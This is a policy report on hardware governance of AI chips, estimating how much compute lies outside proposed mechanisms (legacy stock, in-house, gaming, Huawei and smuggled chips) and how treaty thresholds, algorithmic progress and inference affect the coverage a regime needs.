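# AI Chips Outside Hardware Governance: Existing Stock, Domestic Chips and Grey Markets

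## Hardware governance and the chips it does not reach

Hardware governance of AI means building features into AI chips, or into their firmware and servers, that report where and how people use the chips or limit that use. Governments could require such features through export rules, domestic law or a treaty. This is part of a wider approach that treats computing power ("compute") as the easiest part of AI development to regulate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sets out the usual case for this approach: training a large model takes a physical site that uses a lot of electricity, export controls can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and arithmetic operations, unlike ideas and data, come in countable units.

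A feature built into a chip controls only that chip, though. A new law requiring the feature would not by itself change the millions of AI chips already in data centres, and a country that refused to join would go on making chips without it. People also smuggle chips, resell them, and run AI models on graphics cards meant for games. Whether hardware governance can work therefore depends a good deal on the chips it does not reach.

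### Why training takes so many chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the many simultaneous multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, including the H100 (2022) and the newer Blackwell series. Google designs the TPU, Amazon designs Trainium and Huawei designs Ascend. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, an H100 cost about $34,000 at release, and a single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven.

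These chips are used for training, which changes a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and for inference, which uses the finished weights to answer new inputs (SemiAnalysis, *AI inference*). Most compute rules apply to training, before the model exists. Once it exists, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run it.

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so one chip running at its peak would need nearly 160 years to reach that threshold. Ten thousand H100s would need six days at their peak, or about two weeks at a more realistic 40% of it. Some researchers would raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which 100,000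 H100s would reach in the same two weeks. According to Epoch AI, frontier projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

Developers use many chips to fit the model in memory as well as to save time. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, and a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so storing it takes thirteen H100s. Training needs several times more memory than that for intermediate results. Developers therefore split both the model and its training data across many chips, which have to exchange results at every step. Slow links leave expensive hardware idle, so developers pack the chips into one site, or a few sites, with very fast networks. A hundred thousand chips at 1,000 watts each draw 100 megawatts, or about 200 megawatts with servers, networking and cooling, which is hard to hide. However, Ansari counts distributed training, in which a developer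 spreads one run over several places, among the main threats to compute-based rules.

Inference is much easier than training to spread across separate sites. One copy of a large model fits on a server or a rack, and copies serving different customers do not need to exchange data. At 40% of peak, 64 H100s would need about six years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP of training, and the resulting model would be badly out of date, but the same chips could immediately run a model that someone else had trained. A small group of chips outside the rules is therefore a minor problem for a limit on training and a more serious one for a limit on use.

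### The H100-equivalent and what it leaves out

Chips differ so much in computing power that counting units is of little use. The common measure is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an Nvidia H100. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that two Amazon data-centre campuses built for the AI company Anthropic held about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Each Trainium2 is about two-thirds of an H100e, so the total is about 870,000 H100e.

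H100e is calculated from specification sheets, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database that popularised it, calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance. Its most obvious omission is memory. Nvidia's H200 contains the same processing die as the H100, as IFP, a Washington think tank, notes in a report on chip exports, so the two count as equal in H100e. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most leading AI chips) against the H100's 80, and it runs models better. H100e also leaves out how fast data moves between memory and processor, and the speed of the links between chips, which large training runs depend on.

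These omissions are large enough to distort a count. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li at Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold over the year, while ordinary 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If newer chips outpace older ones in memory and communication as well as in raw arithmetic, then a count in H100e overstates how much old chips contribute to running agents, and so slightly overstates how much concern they warrant.

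For Chinese chips, the error is probably in the same direction, but for a different reason. Performance also depends on the software that schedules the work and drives the chip, and developers have written most AI software with Nvidia's hardware in mind. An Ascend chip and the fraction of an H100 that it matches on paper may therefore not do equal work. H100e is adequate for a first estimate of who holds how much computing power, but it is a poor guide to what a particular stock of chips can do.

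### What the mechanisms are meant to do

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in a chip, its firmware or its server that reports or limits the chip's location or use. Proposed mechanisms have one or more of three functions. They can report location, for example by answering a signal from a server at a known place. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the response time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Engineers have already demonstrated this method on H100s (Dorsey, 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*). Mechanisms can also limit use, for example by requiring an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator must renew for the chip to keep working. Finally, they can attest to workloads, which means giving an outside party trustworthy evidence of, say, how much computation a training run used, without revealing the code or data.

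*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early and influential report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), described all but the location check. It said that chips alone would not be enough, and that somebody would also have to track who owns them and, in some settings, inspect them for tampering.

### Which chips escape, and why

In this report, a chip is governed if it carries a working mechanism under an agreed set of rules, and ungoverned otherwise. Chips can end up ungoverned in several ways.

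The most obvious gap is legacy chips, which were sold before a mechanism became compulsory. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. A hardened security module cannot be added to a chip after it is made. A firmware update could partly substitute for one, and CNAS proposed such an update as a first stage for exported chips. But the owner has to install it, and CNAS warned that designers of commercial security features do not usually plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. The old chips will also remain in use for years, since their typical working life is three to six years, according to You et al.

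Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centres, so a rule that takes effect at sale or export does not cover chips that go straight from the factory to their designer. These in-house chips are a sizeable part of the market. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A differently drafted rule could reach these chips, because their owners are few, rich and easy to find. Minor vendors are harder to track, because each sells little and the best public count, Epoch AI's sales database, covers only the five biggest designers.

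Nvidia and AMD also sell graphics processors for computer games, and these gaming cards perform the same sort of arithmetic as AI accelerators. You et al. leave them out of their estimates but acknowledge that some AI practitioners use them. CNAS wanted mechanisms mainly on data-centre chips, with some limited features on consumer cards if export controls were ever extended to them. It would have preferred chip firms to make the two product lines more different. Its reluctance to cover consumer cards is understandable, because ordinary shops sell them to a vast number of people, nearly all of whom will never train a large model. A compulsory licence on gaming hardware would improve safety little and cause a lot of resentment.

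Chips from rival states fall outside hardware governance because no one in the regime has authority over the maker. CNAS argued that a small number of allied countries could put mechanisms into all cutting-edge chips because they hold the supply chain. That is true of chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer on which nearly every leading designer relies, but not of chips from Huawei, which developed a separate manufacturing chain after US controls restricted its access to TSMC. Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. It allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, so some of these "domestic" chips depend on foreign production that a stricter regime might have stopped. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by about three to four years through 2030. A government that wants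 compute badly enough can make up some of that gap by using more chips.

Smuggled and resold chips are the hardest to count. They move through the grey market, the trade outside a maker's authorised channels. Some of this resale is legal where it happens, even though the chips were exported illegally. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly selling H100s that US rules bar from China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. With this much uncertainty, an inspector could hardly certify that a regime covers nearly everything.

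Chips smuggled so far have no compulsory governance mechanism for their owners to disable. Future smuggled chips might, but the mechanism would have to withstand tampering by an owner who has every reason to disable it and whom no inspector can visit. If a chip stopped responding to location checks, the authorities would know that something was wrong with it but not where it was.

These classes overlap. An H100 made in 2023 and now running in Shenzhen is both a legacy chip and a smuggled one, so adding up separate estimates for each class would count it twice.

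### How much is in force

As far as the public record shows, no hardware-enabled mechanism is compulsory on AI chips anywhere as of December 2026. The closest thing to a mandate is the US Chip Security Act, a bill on location verification. In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed it among three bills under consideration for the annual defence bill. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

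Even if the Chip Security Act became law, it would not cover chips that stay in the United States, which has taken 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, by Epoch AI's estimate. The version that a House committee passed in March, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It also accepts periodic audits at the buyer's premises as a "chip security mechanism", so a chip could comply without new hardware.

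The technology is further along than the law, at least for location. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had developed technology that could meet some of the bill's requirements. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could implement it, though he has nothing in writing. Nvidia's industry association has called the same requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but a working demonstration on H100s makes that technical objection hard to believe.

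H100s already contain counters that record operations, which could help verify limits on training, but they were designed for debugging, and Ansari judges them the weakest option against a determined cheat. Ansari reviewed twenty mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would most need, such as tamper-resistant metering of computation on the chip, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would then take four more years to spread widely. If the leading firms began in January 2027, coverage would become wide between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

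The coverage share, or governed compute as a fraction of all AI compute, is about zero today. It could rise quickly once a mandate took hold, because the computing power that chipmakers add each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, so new chips soon provide more compute than old ones. Even a high share can leave a lot of compute ungoverned. If the world held 100 million H100e and 99% of it were governed, the ungoverned remainder would be 1 million H100e, ten times what the two-week run of 10²⁶ FLOP required. Whether governed chips can hold enough of the world's compute for the rules to bind depends both on how much ungoverned compute exists and on whether one owner could bring that much together in one place and network it.

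## Deciding how much compute must be covered

How much ungoverned compute a regime can tolerate depends on its purpose. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) sorts the uses of compute governance into visibility (knowing who is computing what), allocation (steering compute towards some users and away from others) and enforcement (stopping what the rules forbid). A government could use hardware mechanisms for four narrower goals: to catch illegal exports, to see most frontier training, to slow its rivals, or to prevent anyone from training a model above a certain size. A regime that covered 95% of the world's AI compute would achieve some of these goals but could still fail at the last.

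### What each goal requires

To catch illegal exports, a government needs mechanisms on exported chips and few others. A location check on a server bound for Malaysia works whether or not a server in Virginia has one, and each governed chip found in the wrong country is a success. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that a chip should have to attest to its location to work, because a check that the owner can switch off cannot establish where the chip is. The main gap is chips that smugglers buy at home and then take abroad, since a rule limited to exports would not cover them. Chips already in the wrong country are a loss, but they do not make new diversions harder to detect.

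To see most frontier training, a regulator needs high coverage of a few companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was probably under half of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A regulator could therefore watch the largest American developers while ignoring more than half of all AI compute, though it would also need some way to reach the Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, so the regulator would have few chip owners to deal with. The number of models is also manageable, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.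 The regulator could miss a training run and still meet its goal of seeing most of them.

Slowing a rival is a matter of degree. It depends on the rival's compute relative to one's own, so each chip denied helps a little. The difference is already large in places: Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Suppose that smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, as in the middle estimate above, and that governance features could have kept all of them out. China would then have two-thirds of its current compute. The compute behind frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a cut of a third equals about three months of that growth. This conversion is crude and leaves out the chips' value for running models, but even a regime with large gaps in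 coverage would cause some delay.

Prevention requires stricter coverage, because a single run defeats it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training above a fixed size. It argues that even if new chips soon vastly outnumber old ones, the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) similarly holds that any capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control. A ban therefore has to keep the ungoverned remainder small enough that no single owner has the compute for a forbidden run.

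### From a threshold to a number of chips

Turning a training threshold into a number of chips takes one line of arithmetic:

chips = FLOP ÷ (operations per second × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one H100 completes about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The number of chips a run needs is its total FLOP divided by that figure. The costs below use Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s and exclude buildings and electricity.

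| Size of training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Approximate cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | $9 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | $90 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | $900 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | $9 billion |

The number of chips needed depends on the assumed arithmetic precision and length of the training run. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which the two-week estimate in the previous section assumed, doubles the peak speed and so halves the number of chips. The choice of 100 days is more doubtful. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but that trend may end after 2027. A commercial developer who waits for better chips and algorithms can overtake one who started early, which limits how long a run is worth continuing. The managers of a secret project under a treaty would have less reason to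 hurry. If they could not get new chips anyway, they might run the old ones for a year, in which case 8,000 H100s would be enough for 10²⁶ FLOP. A ban that tolerates some uncovered chips should allow for runs of that length.

The formula also counts only the final training run, which produces the finished model. Developers first use compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. A group trying to reach the frontier by itself would therefore need more chips than the table lists. But a group repeating a published recipe could skip much of the experimenting, so an inspector is safer using the table than a higher estimate.

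Today's industry can carry out training runs of all four sizes. The largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, which is what 146,000 H100s could do in 100 days. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.2 million), so a 10²⁷ run would have occupied about a sixth of its compute for 100 days. Two years earlier, OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e, and the same run would have taken all of it for more than nine months. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers, had 615,000 H100e, enough for two such runs at once. Single sites are also growing quickly. Lee (2025) reports that the largest data center at the time could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, and expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Fairwater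 could then finish a 10²⁷ run in about a week.

Epoch AI's low estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 290,000 H100e, which equals the requirement for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same table. Those chips are spread among many owners, and it is unlikely that anyone could gather them all for one run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would require only 290 H100e, which one mid-sized company could own. Whether smuggled chips threaten a ban therefore depends heavily on the ban's compute threshold.

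### Where the proposals draw the line

Several groups have proposed treaties or national laws with specific compute figures. Most of these proposals set a training threshold, above which a run is illegal or needs permission, and a registration floor, the cluster size above which the owner must declare the chips or accept controls on them. The floor protects the threshold because a large undeclared run would require a large undeclared cluster, which the floor prohibits.

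Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the strictest limits. They would ban training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, would allow much larger runs. Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, covers the licensing part of the plan in a short brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute gives a worked example of a cap in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), is mainly about how to enforce a pause. It mentions 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example of the figures that regulators discuss, although Koopmanschap and Barten list it as the threshold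 for that proposal's ban.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence, registration or monitoring above | Registration floor | Floor in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100e | 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP (example) | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | about 100 |
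| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | about 1,000 |

The two plans set different requirements for hardware above their floors. Miotti and colleagues would require data centres to hold a licence, which brings hardware tracking and checks on customers. Aguirre would require chips in clusters with fast internal links to get regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Both plans also cap speed. Miotti and colleagues set their cap at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s, at which a 10²⁷ FLOP run would take about eight years. Aguirre's cap is 10²⁰ FLOP per second and applies to running a model.

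The thousandfold difference between the bans affects how much current training they would prohibit, as well as future training. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is one five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute and is below that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues, who chose this threshold, count between 50 and 100 models trained above it by mid-2025. They chose it because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and to leave a margin for better algorithms. A threshold of 10²⁷ is above every training run with a public estimate, but it might still restrict current developers. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and if training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, some developer has probably passed 10²⁷ since then without disclosing it.

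The lower ban requires far more coverage. In the earlier example of a world with 100 million H100e, 99% of it governed, the remaining million would be enough for some 3,400 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. It would be enough for only about three simultaneous runs of 10²⁷, and only if a few owners held nearly all of it. Inspectors could therefore tolerate a scattered million H100e under the higher ban, but would have to find almost every cluster of any size under the lower one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to break down as thresholds fall.

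Scher and colleagues' floor of 16 H100e follows from their thresholds. Assuming 8-bit training at 50% utilisation, they calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the monitored range begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the forbidden range begins. An owner just below the floor would need slightly longer. They also considered privacy and practicality, since very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips and a lower floor would be harder to enforce. By the formula above, a cluster at Aguirre's floor would need about 79 years to reach the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, but only nine or ten months to reach 10²⁵, where registration begins.

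A rule meant only to make training visible can set a higher threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later rescinded, required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and on data centres capable of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* recounts. The data-centre threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, roughly 6,000 times Scher and colleagues' floor.

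Distributed training is a known weakness of floors, because a training run could be split across small clusters that are each legal, and research is making this more practical. One proposal is to limit the memory of undeclared clusters as well as their speed, since a cluster with little memory is poorly suited to training a large model, however fast its chips are. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. Barnett thinks a memory limit might be enough, and that if it were not, governments could lower the permitted cluster size, though this would require more intrusive tracking.

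### Why the target shrinks

All these numbers describe the compute a given capability takes now. Researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same performance. Estimates of this reduction range from 3× to 60× a year, according to Barnett. The range is probably so wide partly because there is no agreed unit for capability.

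At the lowest estimate, 3× a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 27 in three years. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take 3.7 × 10²⁴, and the 29,000 H100s would fall to about 1,100. A capability that takes 290 H100s today would take 11, fewer than the 16 that could go undeclared under the strictest proposal. At 60× a year, the factor would be 216,000, and two H100s could do the work of 290,000. That rate seems very unlikely to last three years, but a far slower one would still put a regime in trouble.

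Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the 3× rate. Steady improvement would give a regulator time to see that a threshold was becoming too high, but a jump of that size might not.

Algorithmic progress reduces the H100e that a run needs, so it makes old hardware more dangerous. Better chips reduce only the number of physical units, and the need in H100e stays the same. An unregistered H100 that still works in 2029 will perform as many operations as it does today, but each operation will achieve more. Chips are retired more slowly than the need falls, so many of today's chips will still be running when the number needed has fallen 27-fold.

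Algorithmic progress undermines some of the four goals more than others. A regulator who wants to see frontier training can keep tracking the largest runs, which have so far grown even as algorithms improved. Denying chips is still useful for export control and for slowing rivals. A ban on a particular capability is much harder to maintain, because the compute needed to violate it falls every year.

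Regulators could lower the threshold as algorithms improve. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission amend its threshold without a full vote of Parliament, and the international agency Aguirre proposes could raise or lower its cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts regularly revise the threshold using broad capability tests. If a new model matched an older one while using a tenth of the compute, the panel would have a reason to lower the threshold. Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it.

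Lowering the threshold keeps the rule up to date but makes it harder to enforce, because the amount of compute that can be left ungoverned shrinks by the same factor. If the threshold falls by a factor of three each year, a regime that can tolerate at most 29,000 ungoverned H100e under one owner must reduce that to below 10,000 within a year and below 3,300 within two. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms as well as compute, though they acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. A commenter on *A Narrow Path* also objected that monitoring large data centres does little to block algorithmic progress. Without some limit on research, a hardware ban can provide a few years'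 delay at most.

### Whether compute measures danger

Sceptics object more basically that training compute is a poor proxy for what a model can do, let alone for the harm it might cause. Two models trained with the same FLOP can differ greatly if one has better data or a better design. Reasoning models also become more capable when they run for longer on each problem, but a training threshold does not count that compute. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation, which keeps the small model's own training compute low. And the final training run, which thresholds usually count, is a minority of what a developer spends on compute.

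A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for applying the rules to developers. A company would come under regulation when its annual spending on AI research or on compute passed a threshold. The regulator would then look at everything the company did, including how it guarded its algorithmic secrets and whether insiders could sabotage its safety systems. This approach suits a regulator who wants to see most frontier training, because frontier developers are few and very large, and their spending appears in accounts that auditors already check. It is of little use against a group that trains a model in secret, because such a group would be unlikely to declare its budget.

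Most defenders of compute thresholds concede that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. Al Ramiah and colleagues call it "pragmatic, albeit indirect". They defend it because a developer can estimate the FLOP of a training run before starting, and an outsider can count them the same way for every model. Tests of dangerous capabilities can look only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and a finished model can be tested only after training. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it exists. The proxy also has a good record. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that more training compute has generally gone with more capable models, in line with scaling laws, the regularities by which a model's errors fall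 as its compute grows.

Some loopholes depend on how compute is counted. Aguirre would count a distilled model's compute to include that of the larger model it was distilled from, as well as data preparation and fine-tuning. That closes the loophole in principle, provided the developer discloses where the training data came from. Models that gain ability by running for longer on each question are harder to cover, because a count of training FLOP cannot include compute used after training.

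The sceptics are right that no FLOP figure marks the point where danger begins. Compute still works well as a first filter, because the most capable general models have come from very large training runs, but a ban needs more than a filter. The less reliable compute is as a proxy for danger, the more margin a cautious government must leave, and each tenfold increase in that margin means a tenfold reduction in the compute that can be left uncovered. Much of the burden in Scher and colleagues' proposal comes from this uncertainty.

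### When a dangerous model already exists

Everything so far assumes that the dangerous model has not yet been trained. Once someone has trained it, limits on training no longer contain the danger, and the rules have to cover inference. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Thirteen H100s have enough memory to hold those weights, and even the strictest floor would not require their owner to declare the chips.

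Developers save many copies of a model's weights during training, on different machines and at different stages, and Barnett argues that no one yet knows how to prove to a suspicious foreign government that every copy has been deleted. Even after a reported deletion, a regime would therefore have to monitor at least the developer's inference and watch for theft. If the weights had leaked or the developer had published them, the regime would have to cover every cluster able to run the model.

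The first dangerous model may soon be followed by one that anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. If a dangerous capability followed the same pattern, a government that noticed it in a closed model would have about half a year before anyone could download a similar model.

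Monitoring inference is also technically harder than monitoring training. To find forbidden training, inspectors look for one very large job on tightly connected chips, whereas harmful inference can look much like ordinary use. Barnett describes two approaches: detecting forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or verifying that a chip runs only approved models. Either would require supervising even small clusters, and the first could require inspecting what private customers ask.

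Modifying an existing model falls in between. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running models that predate their treaty, since many of the weights are already public, but would ban further training of those models above 10²³ FLOP. On the assumptions they use for their floor, 16 H100s would reach that limit in about ten weeks. A floor that makes training a forbidden new model take two years therefore protects much less against forbidden changes to an old one.

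How much inference a regime must cover depends on how many copies of the model it takes to do harm. If the danger is a model that can automate AI research, a small cluster may be too slow to matter, and the large data centres where thousands of copies could work together are the easiest to monitor. Barnett makes a similar point about models that are dangerous only when they use a lot of compute per task. But if one copy could guide an attacker through making a pathogen, a regime would need to cover clusters too small to be registered under any of these proposals.

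## Counting the chips and projecting how fast old ones lose weight

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI compute by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The stock tripled in 2025, so makers added about 13 million H100e that year. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which implies roughly another 33 million in 2026. That probably brings the total to a little over 50 million by December 2026, so 50 million is a reasonable round figure for the legacy stock that a mandate starting in January 2027 would not cover.

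Some published totals are lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave "more than 15 million" in January 2026, a figure that later estimates have replaced. Other totals count only chips that are running. If chips take three months to go from delivery to use, about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025. If they take six months, about 12 million were. A regulator should use the figure for chips sold, because chips that aren't running yet can be used for training later.

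### From revenue to chips

Most chip companies do not publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI works backwards from money. For Nvidia, the largest seller, the method is:

chips = revenue from AI computing × share of that revenue from one chip model ÷ average price of that model

Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Its earnings commentary suggests that the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) brought in about 80% of this. At an average price of $28,200, that makes 2.9 million chips. Epoch AI's full model also removes some software and cloud revenue and shifts the figures to calendar quarters. Its sales data for 2024 add up to 2.7 million chips.

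Price is the weakest of the three inputs. Epoch AI's range for a Hopper chip in 2024 runs from $25,000 to $32,000, partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, which cost more. One good check on the result is a late-2025 statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million for the same period. The Blackwell figure is about 15% too low, and since each Blackwell chip has the computing power of more than two H100s, the shortfall is about a million H100e. That is a small error for an estimate made from outside the company, but it is several times the compute of a very large training run.

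Epoch AI has less evidence for other makers. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google and divides that by an estimated chip price, based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. It has the least confidence in its Amazon estimate, which relies mainly on one company statement about Trainium2 volumes. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. It has also added Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, using the company's annual report.

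In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. An interval that wide around 20 million would run from 14 to 28 million. The interval for the world total should be narrower, because an overestimate for one maker can offset an underestimate for another, but errors that affect every maker would not cancel.

Epoch AI's count leaves out gaming cards, Nvidia chips sold before 2022, chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold, and the L40, a lower-grade data-centre chip that Epoch AI rounds to zero. These omissions lower the count, but Epoch AI also never subtracts chips that have broken or been scrapped, which raises it. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty about price, but the omitted hardware still matters to an inspector because nobody has a baseline for it.

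### Who owns the chips and where they are

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100 equivalents, and Meta had about 2.3 million. Much of the legacy stock therefore belongs to a few companies that regulators can contact directly.

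The other 29% came to 5.8 million H100e. If the share is the same today, it is about 14.5 million. It includes SpaceX, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Chinese firms, and a sizeable group of buyers that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists only as "Other". An agreement with the five big owners could cover most old chips and still leave more compute outside it than the whole world had at the end of 2024.

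Ownership data also do not fully show who controls the chips. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear, and some data centres belong jointly to a technology company and outside investors. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its figure for Chinese owners, but Nvidia's revenue includes the original sale, so the world total counts most of them under the wrong owner.

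The United States has received 72% of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These shares come mostly from customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports from the same data that the US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share of the number of chips is higher, at about 18%, so the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

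*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used an earlier dataset built from individual sites, similarly put the United States at about 75% of the total performance it tracked and China at 15%. The two methods agree closely on the United States but less so on China, where export controls, smuggling and secrecy make both customs records and lists of known sites less reliable.

### A simple model of the legacy stock

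If every new AI chip is governed from a set date, nobody retires an old one, and total compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then legacy chips' share of total compute after *t* years is 1 ÷ *g*ᵗ. With *g* at 2.5, that share is 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6.4% after three.

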